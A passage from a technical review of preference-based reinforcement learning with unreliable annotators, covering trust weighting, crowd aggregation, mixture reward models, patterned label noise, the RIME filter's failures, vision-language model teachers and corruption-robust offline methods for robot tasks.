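They then tried all 66 mixtures of ten annotators. When it started from zero, TTP found the correct orientation in about 99% of runs in which reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it learned the opposite reward when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Guessers had little effect, so three reliable annotators can in principle outvote two reversed ones even if five others guess. Starting from a reward network with ordinary random weights is also fairly safe. With typical initial reward gaps, TTP found the correct orientation in at least 92% of runs for every mixture tested that had more reliable than reversed annotators.

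Crowd-BT has the same weakness. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, annotators answered correctly about a third of the time on average. Crowd-BT ordered only 10.9% of item pairs correctly, compared with 17.1% for the plain model, so its ranking was almost completely reversed. Checking each annotator on five pairs with known answers before training raised Crowd-BT's figure to 89.7%. TTP has no such check, although Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information of this kind in future work.

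They also prove that, with rescaled trust, the labels determine everything except the sign and a harmless added constant. The proof requires different annotators to label some of the same pairs. In the robot experiments, no two annotators label the same pair, and only the shared reward network connects their labels.

### TTP on robot tasks

The robot experiments cover four tasks, but only three of them (Sweep Into, Door Open and Cheetah) include a comparison with the label filter RIME, the label-blending method MCP and PEBBLE. Each comparison uses four simulated annotators, three of them reliable, and ten runs per method.

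When the fourth annotator's labels were reversed, TTP succeeded in about 85% of attempts on Sweep Into, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME levelled off at about half of TTP's rate. On Cheetah, TTP reached a return of about 800, while RIME, the next best method, reached about 570. TTP also kept a high success rate on Door Open, where PEBBLE's fell sharply. These gains are large, but TTP was designed for this setting.

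TTP's advantage shrinks when the fourth annotator guesses instead. On Sweep Into, RIME learned faster at first and TTP overtook it only later. On Cheetah, TTP's lead appeared in the second half of training. With one guesser among four annotators, only about 12.5% of the labels on clear pairs are wrong, which PEBBLE can often tolerate. Reversing a guesser's labels also recovers no information.

The fourth task, Walker, tests only TTP, with five annotators and different label budgets. With two reliable annotators and three guessers, the return at 500 labels was 263. Replacing one guesser with a reversed annotator raised it to 533. This was the largest gain from four such replacements, which averaged 98 at 500 labels and 36 at 1,000. By 3,000 labels the difference had disappeared. With five runs per condition, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but their direction fits the theory that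 a reversed annotator is more useful than a guesser.

TTP gives each annotator a single trust value. In the synthetic tests, an annotator who reversed half of the answers at random received a trust value near zero. A single value can't show that an annotator judges walking accurately but turning poorly.

### Averaging many imperfect annotators

TTP assumes that one reward is right for everyone. Other methods start from the fact that groups of people give conflicting labels, either by mistake or because they want different things.

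*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulates 100 annotators who all judge by the same ground-truth reward but have different mixtures of B-Pref's flaws. Each reverses between 0 and 20% of answers. The experiments therefore test annotators who err differently, although the title suggests annotators who want different things. The method doesn't use the annotators' identities.

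It splits each reward network into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a state and action into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, and the decoder turns a sample from that distribution into a reward. A penalty keeps every distribution close to the same fixed bell curve. This penalty is weighted 100 times as heavily as the preference loss, so the network can give a state a distinctive reward only when the labels strongly support it. When several networks score the same state, the ones whose distributions are further from the bell curve get more weight, since they have apparently learned more about that state.

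On Walker, PEBBLE's return fell from about 1,000 with a perfect teacher to roughly half that with the 100 annotators, and the new method recovered nearly all of the loss. It also came close to the perfect-teacher result on Button Press and Hammer, with a smaller gain on Sweep Into. The penalty needed to be strong. On Cheetah, raising its weight from 1 to 10 and then 100 increased the return from about 200 to 400 and then almost 600. These tests don't show how the method would handle people with different goals.

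### Several answers to the same pair

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, have every user label every pair and then combine the answers into one label. A majority vote would give a careful user and a careless one equal say. Crowd-PrefRL estimates each user's reliability from how the answers vary together. If users make independent errors and either segment is equally likely to be better, the covariance between two users' answers, written as +1 and −1, is

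$$(1-2\varepsilon_i)(1-2\varepsilon_j).$$

Two users who err 10% of the time have a covariance of 0.64, and two who err 40% of the time have one of 0.04. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each user a weight, which is larger the more closely their answers follow the common pattern. The combined label is the sign of the weighted vote. The program can also use the weights to flag a minority with a different goal, without knowing any correct answers. Like TTP, the method assumes that most users share one understanding of the task.

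Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. In preliminary tests on walking robots, policies trained on the weighted labels usually did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when some users were much more reliable than others.

This approach requires several answers per pair. If seven users each err 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 13% of the time. That vote is worth 0.56 of a perfect label by the formula for the value of labels, while seven answers on seven different pairs are worth 1.12 in total. Spreading the labels out therefore looks twice as efficient, though the formula tends to overrate large numbers of noisy labels. Repeated answers, however, show directly which users disagree with each other, which TTP has to infer through the reward model.

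### Learning more than one reward

If people really want different things, a single reward is a compromise that may suit nobody. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, train a reward model with four parts that can each learn a different way of judging movement. A small network called a router reads the whole segment and decides how much weight each part gets. The reward for a step is the weighted average,

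$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma),$$

where the weights $g_k$ add up to 1. An extra term in the loss keeps the router from sending everything to one part.

PrefMoE learned from fixed sets of labels from real people. On six walking datasets labelled by 100 annotators, it averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same model with only one part, on a scale where an expert policy scores about 100. On five robot-arm tasks with ten annotators, the averages were nearly equal, at 74.6% for PrefMoE and 73.4% for the single-part model. PrefMoE scored lower than the single-part model on Door Open (74.7% to 80.8%), and a much simpler reward model did slightly better than both on Window Close.

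PrefMoE's advantage seems to depend more on the size of the annotator pool than on the task. On the walking datasets, with the number of labels held constant, PrefMoE and the single-part model scored about the same with ten annotators, and PrefMoE moved ahead as the pool grew to 100. If the advantage came only from having a larger network, it would probably have appeared with ten annotators too. When Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score, while the single-part model kept 74%.

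However, the router takes the segment as input, but not the annotator's identity. If two people give opposite labels to the same pair, PrefMoE makes one prediction for both, and the resulting policy follows one blended reward. PrefMoE can learn that people judge different movements by different standards, but it can't tailor the robot's behaviour to each person.

Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, sorts users into a chosen number of groups and trains one reward and one policy for each group. Users rate single segments as good or bad.

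1. An encoder learns to predict how the robot's state changes from step to step. This uses everyone's recorded movements but no ratings, so wrong ratings can't affect it.
2. The program assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's ratings.
3. It refits each group's reward model, giving members' ratings a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0.05. The small weight keeps a group with few members from overfitting.
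4. After eight rounds of steps 2 and 3, it trains a policy for each group.

The tests used 30 simulated users who placed different weight on qualities such as stability, speed and energy efficiency. Each gave only 50 or 100 ratings. Kim and colleagues judged the groupings by their silhouette score, which is near 1 when users' true preferences are close to those of their own group and far from those of other groups. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the qualities the users cared about. With two groups, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, so PREC's advantage was in separating users into finer groups.

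Policies for three or five groups also satisfied users better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. One shared reward mixes conflicting preferences, while 50 ratings are too few to learn a reward for one person. The pattern largely held when the simulation added rating errors, but PREC has not yet been tested on real people's ratings.

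### When to average, trust or separate

Averaging suits annotators who share a goal and make similar numbers of independent mistakes. It is also safer when each person gives too few labels to estimate their reliability. If 100 annotators split 1,000 labels evenly, each gives ten, and the share of correct answers from someone guessing at random has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Many guessers will then look like people who are right 70% of the time. If four annotators split the same 1,000 labels, the standard error is about 3 points, and estimating trust becomes worthwhile if the annotators differ in reliability and only a minority give reversed labels.

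Grouping annotators by preference makes sense when their labels reflect different wishes and the robot can act on each of them. Kim and colleagues have devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind, where each user could have a suitable gait but regulators require evidence that every policy is safe. A few policies, one for each group, are easier to validate than hundreds. A robot that shares a corridor with everyone has to move in one way, so someone still has to decide whose preference counts after the groups are identified.

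The labels alone may not show whether a person is mistaken or wants something else. Someone who prefers slow walking when everyone else prefers fast walking can give the same labels as someone who has confused the buttons. TTP would reverse both people's answers, and PREC would try to give both a policy that matches their labels. A few pairs with an undisputed answer can tell the two people apart, because only the person who confused the buttons will choose a robot that falls over instead of one that walks.

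## When errors depend on what the teacher sees

Giving each annotator a single error rate or trust value assumes that they are equally reliable on every pair. But a careful person may be right every time when one robot walks and the other falls, and do little better than chance when both walk at nearly the same speed. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled clips of simulated robots, and their answers matched the ground truth less often as the gap between the clips' returns shrank. People also miss details that are hard to see, such as a ball half hidden behind a goalpost.

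The mistake teacher errs equally often on every pair, no matter how close the pair is or how the clips look. B-Pref's Equal teacher labels near-equal pairs as ties, but Li and colleagues object that a non-expert may not recognise such pairs reliably. The Stoc teacher errs more often on close pairs, but its errors depend on the hidden reward, not on how the clips look.

Disagreement sampling, the usual way of choosing pairs, adds to the problem. Mu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of the reward networks, that it favours pairs with similar returns. For example, if the networks' estimates of a reward gap vary by 1 in either direction, their predicted preference probabilities range from 0.27 to 0.73 when the true gap is 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 when it is 4. The method therefore tends to select the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

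### A separate chance of reversal for each pair

Li and colleagues replace the constant error rate with a function $N(\sigma^0, \sigma^1)$, the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label on that particular pair. If $P_o$ is the oracle's probability of preferring a segment, the imperfect teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ with probability

$$P_o[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1]\,(1-N) + P_o[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0]\,N.$$

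Uniform noise is the special case in which $N$ equals ε for every pair. With feature-dependent noise, $N$ varies with what the two segments contain, and the overall error rate is the average of $N$ over the pairs the teacher labels. A teacher who mislabels 40% of similar pairs and labels all other pairs correctly has an error rate of 10% if a quarter of the pairs are similar, and 30% if three quarters are.

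Two teachers with the same error rate can harm learning to very different degrees. Bounded losses and filters rely on most labels being correct, but if a teacher is always wrong on a particular tenth of the pairs, there is no correct majority among those pairs.

### Where the errors fall

The simplest pattern is similarity noise, in which $N$ grows as the segments become more alike. One formula that Li and colleagues give is

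$$N = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\lVert \sigma^0 - \sigma^1 \rVert^2}\right),$$

where the distance compares the numbers that describe the two segments. At a distance of 10 the teacher errs 1% of the time, at a distance of 2 it errs 25% of the time, and at a distance of 1 or less it is always wrong. A person who couldn't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time, so the formula is harsher than human confusion at close range. In the experiments, Li and colleagues choose a distance threshold by hand to get the error rate they want.

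Raw distance weights every number in a segment equally, but two segments can differ in many numbers without looking different. The second version therefore compresses each segment with a variational autoencoder (VAE) before measuring distance. A VAE is a network that learns to summarise its input in a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. For Cheetah, it reduces each segment from 1,150 numbers to 128.

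Magnitude noise depends on one chosen feature, such as the size of the joint torques, on the theory that violent movements look unstable and confuse the teacher. If Δ is the average torque in the first segment minus that in the second, then

$$N = \sigma\big(\beta \ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\big).$$

With β = 1 and Δ = 2, $N$ is 0.75. If the same two clips appear in the opposite order, Δ is −2 and $N$ is 0.25. This conflicts with the general model, which assumes that order doesn't matter. Averaged over both orders, $N$ is always one half, so an upper limit on reversals per batch must determine the error rate. How strongly the errors follow the torques then depends on which reversals remain under that limit.

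Uncertainty-aware noise depends on the reward model's predictions rather than on the clips themselves. The program sorts the pairs by the gap between the two clips' predicted total rewards and reverses the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps. At ε = 0.2, if ten pairs have predicted gaps of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and upwards, the teacher mislabels only the first two. The rationale is that pairs that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. However, a real teacher can't see the model's predictions, and the simulated one never labels a hard pair correctly, even by chance.

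Hybrid noise combines a feature score with an uncertainty score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{feature}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

With equal weights (α = 0.5), a pair with a similarity score of 0.9 and an uncertainty score of 0.1 has a combined score of 0.5. A pair with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 has a combined score of 0.75, so it is more likely to get a wrong label. The tests include three hybrids, which combine uncertainty with raw distance, encoded distance or magnitude.

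A worst-case adversarial teacher makes its errors where the filter will miss them, using knowledge no real teacher has. It usually did more harm than uniform noise, though not on Walker.

### What the patterns do to RIME

Li and colleagues tested RIME, the method that discards or reverses labels with a high loss, on the three walking tasks and on the arm tasks Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer. They used error rates from 10% to 40%, with five runs per condition. For the arm, the magnitude feature is the movement of the hand. The table shows average returns on the walking tasks, first with 10% wrong labels and then with 40%.

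| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 / 120 | 652 / 309 | 575 / 102 |
| Small raw distance | 777 / 360 | 585 / 270 | 443 / 89 |
| Small encoded distance | 884 / 94 | 601 / 212 | 402 / 130 |
| Magnitude | 905 / 271 | 642 / 114 | 568 / 107 |
| Small predicted gap | 918 / 113 | 550 / 2 | 460 / 120 |
| Raw distance hybrid | 762 / 170 | 562 / 0.04 | 326 / 91 |
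| Encoded distance hybrid | 829 / 84 | 569 / 251 | 523 / 120 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 / 90 | 522 / 79 | 478 / 58 |

At an error rate of 10%, patterned noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%), counting the adversarial teacher. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the 20 gaps reaches two standard errors, and some are tiny, such as 642 against 652 for magnitude noise on Cheetah. All eight patterns on a task also share one uniform baseline, so a few lucky runs in that baseline would make every pattern look harmful. The share was 46% at an error rate of 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%.

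This count also favors the magnitude hybrid. Li and colleagues tried several values of α and used a separate "optimum" for each condition, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. If "optimum" means the value that lowered the return most, this selection alone would make the hybrid look worse than uniform noise.

The robot arm provides better evidence of harm at low error rates. The next table shows returns at 10% and 30% wrong labels.

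| Where the errors fall | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3,806 / 2,782 | 3,467 / 1,718 | 4,058 / 2,391 |
| Small raw distance | 3,257 / 1,306 | 1,587 / 197 | 1,378 / 851 |
| Magnitude | 3,599 / 3,477 | 2,388 / 3,897 | 3,369 / 1,477 |
| Small predicted gap | 3,215 / 865 | 2,399 / 1,618 | 2,568 / 860 |
| Raw distance hybrid | 3,232 / 1,124 | 2,430 / 385 | 1,748 / 821 |

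At 10%, uniform noise gives better results in all 15 comparisons on the arm, again including those with the adversarial teacher. On Button Press and Hammer, nine of the ten gaps exceed 2.5 standard errors. The drop on Hammer from 4,058 to 1,378 shows how much the placement of errors can matter when their number stays the same.

The largest effects on the walking tasks come at high error rates on Cheetah. With 40% wrong labels, RIME's return is 309 under uniform noise, but only 0.04 under the raw distance hybrid and 2 when the errors fall on small predicted gaps. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Since Cheetah's reward counts backward movement as zero, a return near zero means the robot either stands still or runs backward.

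Walker shows the opposite effect. At 40% noise, the return is 360 with raw distance noise and 120 with uniform noise, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. However, RIME's results differ most between laboratories for uniform noise on Walker. At 30%, every pattern except two hybrids looks less harmful than uniform noise when compared with Li and colleagues' own baseline, but all of them would look more harmful when compared with the much higher return that Cheng and colleagues reported.

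### Why errors on similar clips can be harmless

Li and colleagues' explanation is that raw distance noise has a mild effect because it mislabels nearly equal segments, so each wrong label misstates only a small difference. Uniform noise also reverses labels on pairs where one segment is much better.

The training formula points to another reason. A label changes the network's weights in proportion to

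$$(P - y_0)\,\big(\nabla \hat R_0 - \nabla \hat R_1\big),$$

where $\nabla \hat R_i$ describes how the total score of segment $i$ responds to each weight. If the segments consist of nearly the same numbers, the two responses are nearly the same too and almost cancel. The label pushes one clip's score up and the other's down, but both pushes act on the same weights. Even a completely wrong label on two almost identical clips therefore teaches the network very little. A correct one doesn't teach it much either.

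This protection depends on similar clips having similar value, which is less certain on the arm. A gripper closed on the hammer and one closed just beside it produce similar numbers, but only the first can drive the nail. The wrong labels may then fall on comparisons the robot needs for the next stage of the task. That would fit the result on Hammer, where raw distance noise did more damage than uniform noise at all four error rates.

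Magnitude noise also did less harm than uniform noise in several conditions. On Button Press with 40% wrong labels, RIME's return was 2,907 with magnitude noise and 1,238 with uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can recognise the errors more easily because they share a visible feature. But on Cheetah at the same rate, magnitude noise lowered the return from 309 to 114, so a shared feature doesn't always help.

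### Why errors on uncertain pairs escape the filter

RIME detects a wrong label by its high loss, so the model must confidently predict the opposite label. When the model predicts nearly equal total rewards for the two segments, either label has a loss of about 0.69, which is below the 0.972 at which RIME's threshold settled on Walker. With that threshold, RIME keeps a wrong label unless the model predicts that the better segment's total reward is at least about 0.5 higher.

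The table follows four invented pairs from a teacher who errs on the two smallest predicted gaps.

| Probability the model gives the better segment | Size of predicted gap | Teacher's label | Loss | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | Correct | 0.05 | Keep |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | Wrong | 0.80 | Keep |
| 0.48 | 0.1 | Wrong | 0.65 | Keep |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | Correct | 2.30 | Discard |

The filter keeps both wrong labels and discards the correct label on the last pair, which the model confidently ranks in the wrong order. The only correct label left is on a pair the model already ranked correctly. In this example, filtering raises the share of wrong labels from 50% to 67%.

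Repeated over many sessions, this process could produce the collapse on Cheetah. The model receives wrong answers about movements it hasn't yet learned to judge, and after it learns from them, its predicted gaps grow. The teacher then answers correctly about those movements, but the filter treats the correct answers as mistakes.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would discard the correct labels on uncertain pairs along with the wrong ones.

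### Does filtering still pay?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, none of which is designed to detect wrong labels. They report that in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods.

If four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so the figures for Walker and Quadruped are not a sign of failure. RIME also does better in the paper's tables of final returns than in these percentages. Across 32 conditions per walking task, including uniform noise, it misses first place in 26 on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped. Some of the losses are negligible. With 10% uniform noise on Cheetah, for example, RUNE scored 655 and RIME 652.

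On the arm, RIME had the highest return in 33 of the 48 patterned-noise conditions that have results for all four methods. Its main weakness there was Hammer, where it never came first under raw distance noise.

Cheetah is the clearest case against filtering. The table shows returns with 40% wrong labels.

| Where the errors fall | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
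| Small raw distance | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Small predicted gap | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Raw distance hybrid | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

With the hybrid, PEBBLE does about as well as it does with uniform noise, while RIME learns nothing. PEBBLE's runs vary widely, but its lead is still about three standard errors. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hybrid uses each method's own predictions to choose which labels to reverse, so the two methods get different errors. But the result is consistent with the explanation that RIME fails on these errors because of its filter.

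RIME ran with its standard settings, which Cheng and colleagues had chosen for uniform noise. They had found the method sensitive to how quickly its threshold tightens, so other settings might work better against patterns such as magnitude noise, where losses can still distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

The patterns also rank differently across methods. For PEBBLE, the magnitude hybrid was more harmful than uniform noise in 11 of 12 conditions on the walking tasks, but in only 3 of 12 on the arm. So it is hard to call any pattern the most harmful without naming the method and the task.

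### Vision-language models as teachers

The patterns so far are guesses about how a teacher errs. Li and colleagues also used labels from actual models, which make their own mistakes, as the *TREND* experiments did with Gemini. They tested the three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL mentioned earlier (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters) on the football task (Soccer) and on CartPole, where the task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. For comparison, they also applied uniform noise at each model's error rate. Returns on CartPole are negative, and closer to zero is better.

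| Task | Model size | Wrong labels | Return with Qwen's labels | Return with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabeled almost half of the CartPole pairs, yet the robot learned a usable policy from its labels. When the same number of errors were placed at random, the robot failed completely. Li and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions.

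Such labels can be useful. If the model guessed on 91.6% of pairs and was always right on the remaining 8.4%, its error rate would be 45.8%. A thousand labels would then include 84 reliable answers about clear differences, while the guesses would on average favour neither side. If the same error rate applied evenly to all pairs, a thousand labels would be worth only about 7 perfect ones by the earlier formula for noisy labels.

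At lower error rates on CartPole, the order reverses. With 7% wrong labels, uniform noise gave −22 and Qwen's labels gave −158. This could mean that a few consistent mistakes do more harm than a few random ones, but each larger model was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Li and colleagues report that the smallest model led to faster learning than the larger ones, though its final return was the lowest of the three.

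On Soccer, no teacher produced a policy that solved the task. Some mistakes there had nothing to do with similarity. In one pair, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. Such an error can reverse the label on a pair whose values differ greatly, so the argument that similarity noise is mild doesn't apply. The evidence that Qwen's errors follow a pattern consists mainly of example images like this one and doesn't include a measured error rate for each degree of similarity.

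### Methods for patterned errors

If the pattern of errors is known, the program can drop the affected pairs. Li and colleagues tried this on Walker with similarity noise. In one version, they supplied the true error rate and dropped that share of pairs, starting with the most similar. This beat RIME throughout. A second version, without the error rate, kept the least similar 50% of pairs and helped at 30% and 40% wrong labels. The first version is more a best case than something a user could do, because the simulated errors lie on the most similar pairs and dropping exactly that share removes nearly all of them.

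A second approach is to ask clearer questions. S-EPOA first trains the robot, without labels, to perform a variety of distinct behaviours called skills. It then selects pairs by the product

$$(1 + \text{difference between the skills' estimated returns}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement}),$$

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The simulated teacher in these tests guesses when the full episodes behind two clips have similar returns. On a running task for Walker, at the highest of three confusion levels, the teacher could tell apart 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement and 46% of those chosen by S-EPOA. Since guesses are wrong half the time, that would lower the error rate from about 38% to 27%.

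Mu and colleagues report that S-EPOA beat PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME in most tests. Clearer questions explain only part of this lead. S-EPOA trained its skills for 500,000 to 1 million steps before the first label, compared with 9,000 steps of exploration for PEBBLE, and it learned faster even when the teacher made no errors.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to recorded behaviour. The method learns to place segments far apart when a teacher can easily distinguish them, and uses those distances to choose later pairs. When people labelled Walker clips, 87% of their answers matched the ground truth, compared with 67% for a method that chose pairs by disagreement, and the return rose from 266 to 421. With a simulated teacher on Sweep Into, asking only the clearest questions reduced the success rate from 68% to 49%, probably because successive pairs were too similar.

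A program can also send doubtful labels to a better teacher. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) proposes using a vision-language model to label the pairs and two thresholds like RIME's to sort the labels. The program keeps labels with a low loss, treats those with a very high loss as wrong, and asks an oracle about the rest. But a wrong label on an uncertain pair can have a low enough loss to count as clean, so the program keeps it without asking the oracle.

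Changing the loss avoids the need to sort labels at all. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose Soft-TAC, which gives each label the loss

$$\ell = 1 - \tanh(\alpha g),$$

where $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the segment the label prefers and α sets the steepness. With α = ½, this is exactly twice the mean absolute error (MAE) described earlier, so Soft-TAC is a version of MAE with adjustable steepness.

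The loss of a label and the loss of its opposite always add up to 2. If the teacher reverses the label on a pair with probability $N$, the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-N)\,\ell + N(2-\ell) = 2N + (1-2N)\,\ell,$$

where ℓ is now the loss of the correct label. As long as $N$ is below one half, the factor $1-2N$ is positive, and a lower loss on the correct label still means a lower expected loss. Muslimani and colleagues use this property to prove that the best reward function is the same with and without the errors. The proof requires $N$ to be below one half on every pair, a very large α, and a reward function that can rank all the pairs correctly.

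These conditions allow a person to err more on similar clips, as long as they still do better than guessing. A teacher who is always wrong on the hardest pairs violates them. For those pairs, $N = 1$, the factor becomes −1, and training favours the wrong order. The simulated teacher that mislabels every pair with a small predicted gap also violates them, so the theorem doesn't apply to the error pattern that made RIME collapse on Cheetah.

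## Learning from fixed datasets and tuning policies directly

PEBBLE and the methods built on it collect behaviour and labels while they train. Other methods learn from data collected beforehand, usually a large set of recorded movements without rewards and a smaller number of labelled pairs. The standard approach trains a reward model on the labels, uses it to score every recorded step, and then trains the policy on those steps alone, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The robot doesn't move until training is over, which matters if a half-trained robot could break something.

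### Which online findings carry over

With fixed data, a wrong label can't make later comparisons worse, because every segment exists before training begins. The robot also doesn't switch from exploring to learning from labels, a transition in which it could lose its early skills, so RIME's warm start has little benefit.

But online learning can also correct errors by collecting more labels, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. If only three labelled pairs show a crouch and two of the labels are wrong, no later label will correct the reward. Offline algorithms limit the damage by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the robot is unlikely to crouch often if crouches are rare in the data.

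Findings that depend only on the training loss still hold for fixed datasets. Wrong labels still pull strongly on confident predictions, and the model may still memorise them. Bounded losses and small-loss filters can also work. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, consider RIME hard to adapt to fixed data because it collects new labels during training. However, RIME's filter needs only the losses to set its thresholds, so the filter could run on a fixed dataset.

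In online experiments on Hammer, Cheng and colleagues made up for a high error rate by adding labels, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset. Choosing a filter's settings is also harder if the robot can't try out the resulting policies.

### Trimming the comparisons that fit worst

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how good a policy can be when an adversary has altered a share ε of the comparisons. The adversary sees the whole dataset first and can change labels, recorded segments or both. This assumption is much harsher than the mistake teacher, which errs at random. The bounds also cover errors that follow a pattern, as long as they affect at most a share ε of the comparisons.

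The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as speed and torso height. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $x_n$ the difference between the features of the two segments in comparison $n$, and $o_n$ the label. Of the $N$ comparisons, the trimmed likelihood uses only the set $S$ that fits best:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{n\in S} \ln P_\theta(o_n \mid x_n).$$

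There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the program alternates between two steps.

1. With the current weights, it keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that fit best.
2. It refits the weights to those comparisons.

It stops when the fit hardly improves. The ADT filter works in much the same way, except that it raises the dropped share gradually.

For example, suppose the reward is a weight times the distance covered, and one of five labels is wrong. The program first fits the weight to all five labels and gets 0.33. It then drops the label with the highest loss, which is the wrong one, and refits. The other four labels all favour the longer distance, so the weight rises to its upper limit of 2.

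| Comparison | Lead of the chosen segment | Label | Loss at weight 0.33 | Loss at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | Correct | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 m | Correct | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 2 m | Correct | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 m | Correct | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −3 m | Wrong | 1.31 | 6.00 |

The alternation can also go wrong. If the segment chosen in the fifth comparison had been 7 m behind instead of 3 m, the first fit would give a slightly negative weight, so shorter distances would look better. The program would then drop one of the correct labels with a 2 m lead and keep the wrong one. Refitting would make the weight even more negative. A label moves the weight in proportion to the difference in distance, so one extreme comparison can have this much influence. Mandal and colleagues therefore rescale the features and screen out unusual comparisons before trimming.

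The recorded movements may be corrupted even when the weights are accurate, so a second algorithm, also designed to tolerate corrupted data, learns the policy from a separate part of the dataset. If the data leave some weights uncertain, the method starts with all the weights that fit the labels almost as well as the best ones. From the rewards these weights define, it picks the one under which the best policy gains least over a reference behaviour, and plans for that reward. This keeps the method from relying on a high reward that few comparisons support.

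The guarantee limits how far the policy's return can fall below a target policy's. This limit grows with ε at a rate that depends on what the data cover. The last column shows how much the limit shrinks when ε falls from 16% to 1%, assuming that nothing else changes and that the slowest-shrinking term dominates.

| Assumption about coverage | Growth with ε | From 16% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary in every feature direction | Almost ε | About 7 times smaller |
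| Comparisons vary in the directions that matter for the target policy | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 2 times smaller |
| The same, plus a limit on how far the target policy's average features stray from well-covered directions | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 4 times smaller |

Coverage matters because an adversary can concentrate on rare comparisons. If only 2% of the pairs show how firmly the arm should grip the hammer, an adversary who controls 5% of the data can reverse all of those labels. No method could then learn the correct grip from the labels alone.

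For the same reason, the guarantee does not extend to a perfect policy at a fixed ε, however large the dataset. The bound for R³M has the same limitation.

The formulas are far too pessimistic to predict a robot's return. The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bound grows with the square of the episode length. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, it is 100,000 if all other factors are 1, while the highest possible return in DMControl is 1,000. The proofs also assume linear rewards, and Mandal and colleagues expect that extending them to neural networks will be difficult. Like ADT and TREND, the method needs an estimate of the error rate.

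A robot that must avoid rare disasters can be trained to maximize its average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. For this goal, Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove an online bound in which the penalty for each reversed label grows as $1/\alpha$. They tested the method only on a two-step toy problem.

### Fitting the policy to the labels

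Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), mentioned earlier for language models, starts from an existing reference policy and treats a change in an action's probability as its score. If the label prefers action $a_w$ to $a_l$ in state $s$, the predicted probability of that label is

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(a_w|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w|s)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(a_l|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l|s)}\right).$$

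Training minimises $-\ln q$, so a wrong label directly makes the worse action more likely. The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the reference policy takes each side half the time, and left is better. If 10% of the labels are wrong, training settles where the predicted preference for left is 0.9. With β = 1, the robot then goes left 90% of the time and takes the worse side 10% of the time, the same rate as the label errors.

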